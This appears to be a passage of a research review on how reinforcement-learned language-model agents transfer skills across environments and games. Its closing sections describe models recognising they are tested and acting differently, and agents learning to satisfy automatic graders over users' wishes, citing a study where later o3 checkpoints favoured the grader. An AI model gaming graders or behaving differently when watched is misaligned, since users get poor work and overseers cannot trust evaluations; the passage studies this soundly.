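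HarnessBandit was the only method that improved both average scores, but the reason isn't clear. It used each harness between 21 and 32 times, close to the roughly 25 expected from equal use. Its advantage over the shuffled version may come mostly from using one harness per update rather than from choosing harnesses well. Testing a version that rotates through the six harnesses in a fixed order would separate these explanations.

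### Language-model agents in new environments

Xi, Guo and colleagues trained language models in one of five environments at a time and tested them in all five. WebShop is a simulated online shop, and in SearchQA the agent answers questions using a search engine. TextCraft is a text game about making items in Minecraft. In ALFWorld the agent does household tasks, and in BabyAI it moves around a grid. The table gives scores for the larger of their two models, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

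| Training environment | WebShop | SearchQA | TextCraft | ALFWorld | BabyAI | Held-in gain | Held-out gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.59 | 31.19 | 33.63 | 26.56 | 67.00 | – | – |
| WebShop | 86.50 | 33.28 | 40.75 | 24.13 | 79.21 | 57.91 | 4.75 |
| SearchQA | 47.07 | 46.12 | 35.25 | 16.75 | 80.33 | 14.93 | 5.91 |
| TextCraft | 38.30 | 32.19 | 80.88 | 31.50 | 77.95 | 47.25 | 6.65 |
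| ALFWorld | 34.31 | 29.59 | 36.13 | 92.00 | 72.91 | 65.44 | 3.13 |
| BabyAI | 10.25 | 29.41 | 39.25 | 28.13 | 88.79 | 21.79 | −3.23 |

Of the 20 scores in held-out environments, 15 were higher after training than before. But the average held-out gain was only 3.4 points, compared with 41.5 points in held-in environments. The pattern was similar for the smaller model, with 3 billion parameters, which gained an average of 3.3 points in held-out environments and 50.7 in held-in ones.

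Transfer between difficulty levels in the same environment was much stronger. Training the larger model only on easy WebShop tasks raised its score on the hard ones from 17.4 to 77.5. The model had evidently learned much more about shopping on this site than about acting as an agent in general.

Some of the transfer is intuitive. Training on SearchQA raised the WebShop score by 18.48 points, and both environments require good search queries. In Xi and colleagues' example, the untrained model pasted the whole instruction into the shop's search bar, while the trained one searched for the key details.

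The most striking failure was on WebShop, where performance fell from 28.59 to 10.25 after training in BabyAI. Unlike WebShop, BabyAI lists the available actions at every step. Xi and colleagues conclude that the model came to depend on the list and had trouble choosing valid actions without it.

This explanation is plausible but incomplete. TextCraft and ALFWorld don't list the actions either, and the same model improved slightly in both. The smaller model also trained in BabyAI, but its WebShop score rose from 15.30 to 28.36. Adding action lists to WebShop, or removing them from BabyAI, would test the explanation directly.

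Training in several environments reduces but does not remove the problem. When the larger model trained in TextCraft and then BabyAI, its WebShop score fell from 38.30 to 23.0. Xi and colleagues also trained a model on all five environments and got strong results in each, but that leaves no unfamiliar environment to test it in.

One solution is to leave out a different task each time. *MindTopo* (Ge, Liu and colleagues, 2026) did this with five visual puzzles and a 2-billion-parameter model. Each held-out score comes from a separate model trained by reinforcement learning on the other four puzzles.

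| Puzzle | Before training | Puzzle included in training | Puzzle left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which points in a maze connect | 9.20% | 10.10% | 8.20% |
| Which parts of an object can come apart | 32.08% | 38.52% | 31.32% |
| Which sheep are inside a fence | 9.40% | 25.30% | 8.90% |
| Whether a loop is knotted | 11.20% | 42.70% | 15.50% |
| The order of beads on a string | 9.31% | 34.73% | 26.53% |

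Three of the held-out scores are below the untrained model's, but by one percentage point or less, so they are better evidence of no transfer than of harm. The average held-out gain is 3.9 points, and nearly 90% of it comes from the bead puzzle. A tester who had held out only that puzzle would have concluded that the training transfers well.

### Can games teach general reasoning?

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *SPIRAL*, tested whether playing simple games against itself can make a language model better at mathematics. They trained models by self-play on tic-tac-toe, Kuhn poker and a trading game. The models wrote out their reasoning before each move, but their reward depended only on who won. The researchers then tested them on eight benchmarks, six of them in mathematics. For comparison, they trained the same models to imitate 25,000 games played by a larger model, Qwen3-32B.

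| Model | Before training | After imitation | After self-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 34.0 | 39.7 | 44.5 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 39.5 | 46.1 | 49.6 |
| Octothinker-8B-Base | 25.8 | 27.0 | 33.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 23.9 | 25.0 | 25.9 |
| DeepSeek-Distill-Qwen-7B | 60.4 | 58.3 | 61.8 |

Self-play improved all five models and beat imitation every time. The gains were large for the first three, which are base models without the usual training to follow instructions. The other two had already had further training and gained only 2.0 and 1.4 points.

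The games contain no algebra or geometry, so the models can't have learned the mathematics from them. Self-play must have helped the models use what they already knew. It may have taught them to reason more carefully, as Liu and colleagues conclude. They used GPT-4.1 to label the models' reasoning and found that habits such as checking cases one by one became common in both the games and the mathematics.

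Some of the gain could have a simpler explanation. A base model may know the answer but ramble, stop too early or put the answer in the wrong format. The game results suggest that this was a real problem, since Qwen3-4B-Base won only 17.5% of its tic-tac-toe games against Gemini 2.0 Flash, while a player who moved at random won 24.5%. Without self-play, the instruction-tuned version won 57.6% on average across six games, almost as much as the base model's 59.5% after self-play. Ordinary instruction training probably also teaches at least part of what the base model learned from self-play.

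Liu and colleagues also trained models against fixed opponents. Training against a player that moved at random gave no benefit, which is some evidence that extra training on games isn't enough by itself. Training against fixed language models led to smaller gains than self-play, which Liu and colleagues attribute to the model exploiting its opponents' habits instead of continuing to learn. However, the model initially lost every game against one of these opponents. When every game has the same result, the reward gives the model almost nothing to learn from, so this opponent may have been too strong at first.

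#### Rewarding the reasoning

Feng, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *STRATAGEM*, used the same three games but had GPT-4 score the reasoning as well. If $A$ is how much better a game turned out than the model could have expected, the training instead uses

$$A' = A\varphi + 0.2\,\psi$$

where $\varphi$, from 0 to 1, is how far the reasoning relies on general ideas such as expected value, and $\psi$, from −1 to 1, is how well it develops over the game. If the model wins by reasoning only that a king beats a queen, $\varphi$ is 0 and the win itself has no effect.

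The method doubled Qwen3-4B-Base's score on AIME24, a 2024 competition test, from 10% to 20%, or three more correct answers out of 30. Choosing the weight of 0.2 by comparing five values on the same benchmarks probably makes the results look a little better than they would on new ones.

In their rerun of SPIRAL, the trained model scored 45% on another competition test, AMC-23, where the untrained model scored 50%, and it matched the untrained model on AIME24. Liu and colleagues had reported gains of 19 and 10 points on these tests. Across the eight benchmarks that both papers used, the average gain was about 4.4 points in the rerun, compared with 10.5 in the original paper. The size of the benefit from self-play therefore appears to depend heavily on the details of training or testing.

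With GPT-4's scores, the average gain was about 10.3 points. This supports the method, but it is weaker evidence about what can be learned from games alone, because the scores directly reward the style of reasoning that mathematics needs.

#### More games, and a comparison without games

In *GAMESMITH*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had language models write 26 new games, which they expanded into hundreds of variants. They first trained a model to imitate Qwen3-32B's play and written reasoning in these games, then improved it through self-play.

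Their comparisons are the most useful in the three studies because they include imitation of Qwen3-32B on non-game problems, with the same amount of text. The table gives average scores on 13 benchmarks of mathematics, knowledge, logic and spatial reasoning.

| Training | Qwen3-4B-Base | Mistral-Nemo-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45.5 | 43.1 |
| Imitation, new games with the reasoning removed | 28.8 | 8.4 |
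| Imitation, problems that aren't games | 60.8 | 53.7 |
| Imitation, SPIRAL's three games | 60.6 | 42.7 |
| Imitation, new games | 62.5 | 47.9 |
| Imitation, new games, then self-play | 64.9 | 48.8 |

Qwen3-4B-Base gained 19.4 points in total, 17.0 from imitating a larger model and only 2.4 from self-play. Imitating the same larger model on ordinary problems instead of games gained 15.3 points, so most of the improvement didn't require games. Mistral-Nemo improved more from ordinary problems than from the games, even after self-play.

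The version without reasoning shows that the models didn't improve just by learning to put an answer in the right place. But this version also trained them to answer without thinking, which would lower their scores by itself. It also doesn't rule out that the main benefit is learning to write long, orderly reasoning on any subject.

Training on a wider variety of games seemed to help. With the same amount of training data, Qwen3-4B-Base averaged 59.1 after imitating play from 4 families of games and 63.5 after imitating play from 23. Self-play also added 0.3 to 2.8 points for all four models that Li and colleagues tested. Competitive play probably improves reasoning beyond the games, but the extra gain is small when a model has already learned from a stronger one.

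### Tests that are too easy or too hard

A policy may score well on a held-out test only because the test was easy. In *COvolve* (Sygkounas, Hazra and colleagues, 2026), a language model writes both the environments and the policies as programs. It repeatedly creates an environment that the current policies handle badly, then a policy that copes with it. The final agent picks among the policies at random, with probabilities that maximise its average result in whichever of the environments created so far has the lowest average.

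This agent succeeded every time in three standard mazes that had played no part in its development. Sygkounas and colleagues conclude that it had learned to generalise, but note that these mazes are "substantially simpler" than the ones it had developed in. The standard mazes have at most one locked door, while the earlier ones often need several keys in the right order. The latest policy alone also succeeded every time, so the test couldn't reveal any benefit from keeping the older policies. In a driving simulator, where the new town was harder, the mixture of older and latest policies succeeded 71% of the time and the latest policy alone 62%. This difference is uncertain because there were only two runs of each.

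A low score may reflect a hard environment rather than poor transfer, as the chaotic rules in TAPE illustrate. Comparing scores in the same environment before and after training removes much, but not all, of the effect of difficulty. A model that already scores 95% can gain at most five points, and one that never succeeds may get better at the task without its score changing.

A drop in performance after training also doesn't show that a policy has become cautious. The model trained in BabyAI seems to have failed at WebShop because it chose invalid actions, not because it avoided risks.

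Language models add another complication because they may recognise that they are being tested. An invented shop with three products looks unlike a real one, and a model could behave differently once it identifies the shop as artificial in its reasoning. Testing in a new environment doesn't solve this if that environment looks equally artificial.

### When an unwanted strategy transfers

A high held-out gain shows that something useful for earning reward has transferred, but it may not be what the developers wanted to teach. Suppose Anna trains an agent on coding tasks scored by an automatic grader. The agent might learn to write good code, or to work out what the grader checks and satisfy that. The second strategy could also earn high scores on essays, spreadsheets and any other task with a grader. That strategy would look very general by the measures in this section, but its results would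 disappoint Anna whenever the grader's standards differed from hers.

Højmark and colleagues (2026), of Apollo Research and OpenAI, tested for this strategy in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, using versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a single reinforcement learning run that had no safety training. They taught each version that its grader would reward one thing and that its users or developers wanted another. Later versions more often did what the grader would reward.

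The design resembles moving the coin in CoinRun. In ordinary training, pleasing the grader and helping the user usually earn the same reward, so the score can't distinguish them. When the grader and the user want different things, the model's choice helps show which one it favors. The result is good evidence that this run strengthened reward-seeking, but a single run can't show how common the effect is.

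More varied training, the usual remedy for narrow policies, may make this problem worse. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., 2026) presents a mathematical framework for how traits spread during reinforcement learning. It predicts that, for the same total computing power, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, including reward-seeking.

If a policy's training is divided equally among ten environments, a trick that works in only one of them can earn reward in at most a tenth of the episodes, while a strategy of doing whatever the grader rewards can earn it in all of them. Good coding habits that apply everywhere have the same advantage, so variety favours both reward-seeking and competence over narrow tricks, but not one over the other. Held-out scores can't separate the two unless the test includes cases where what the grader rewards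 differs from what the user wants.
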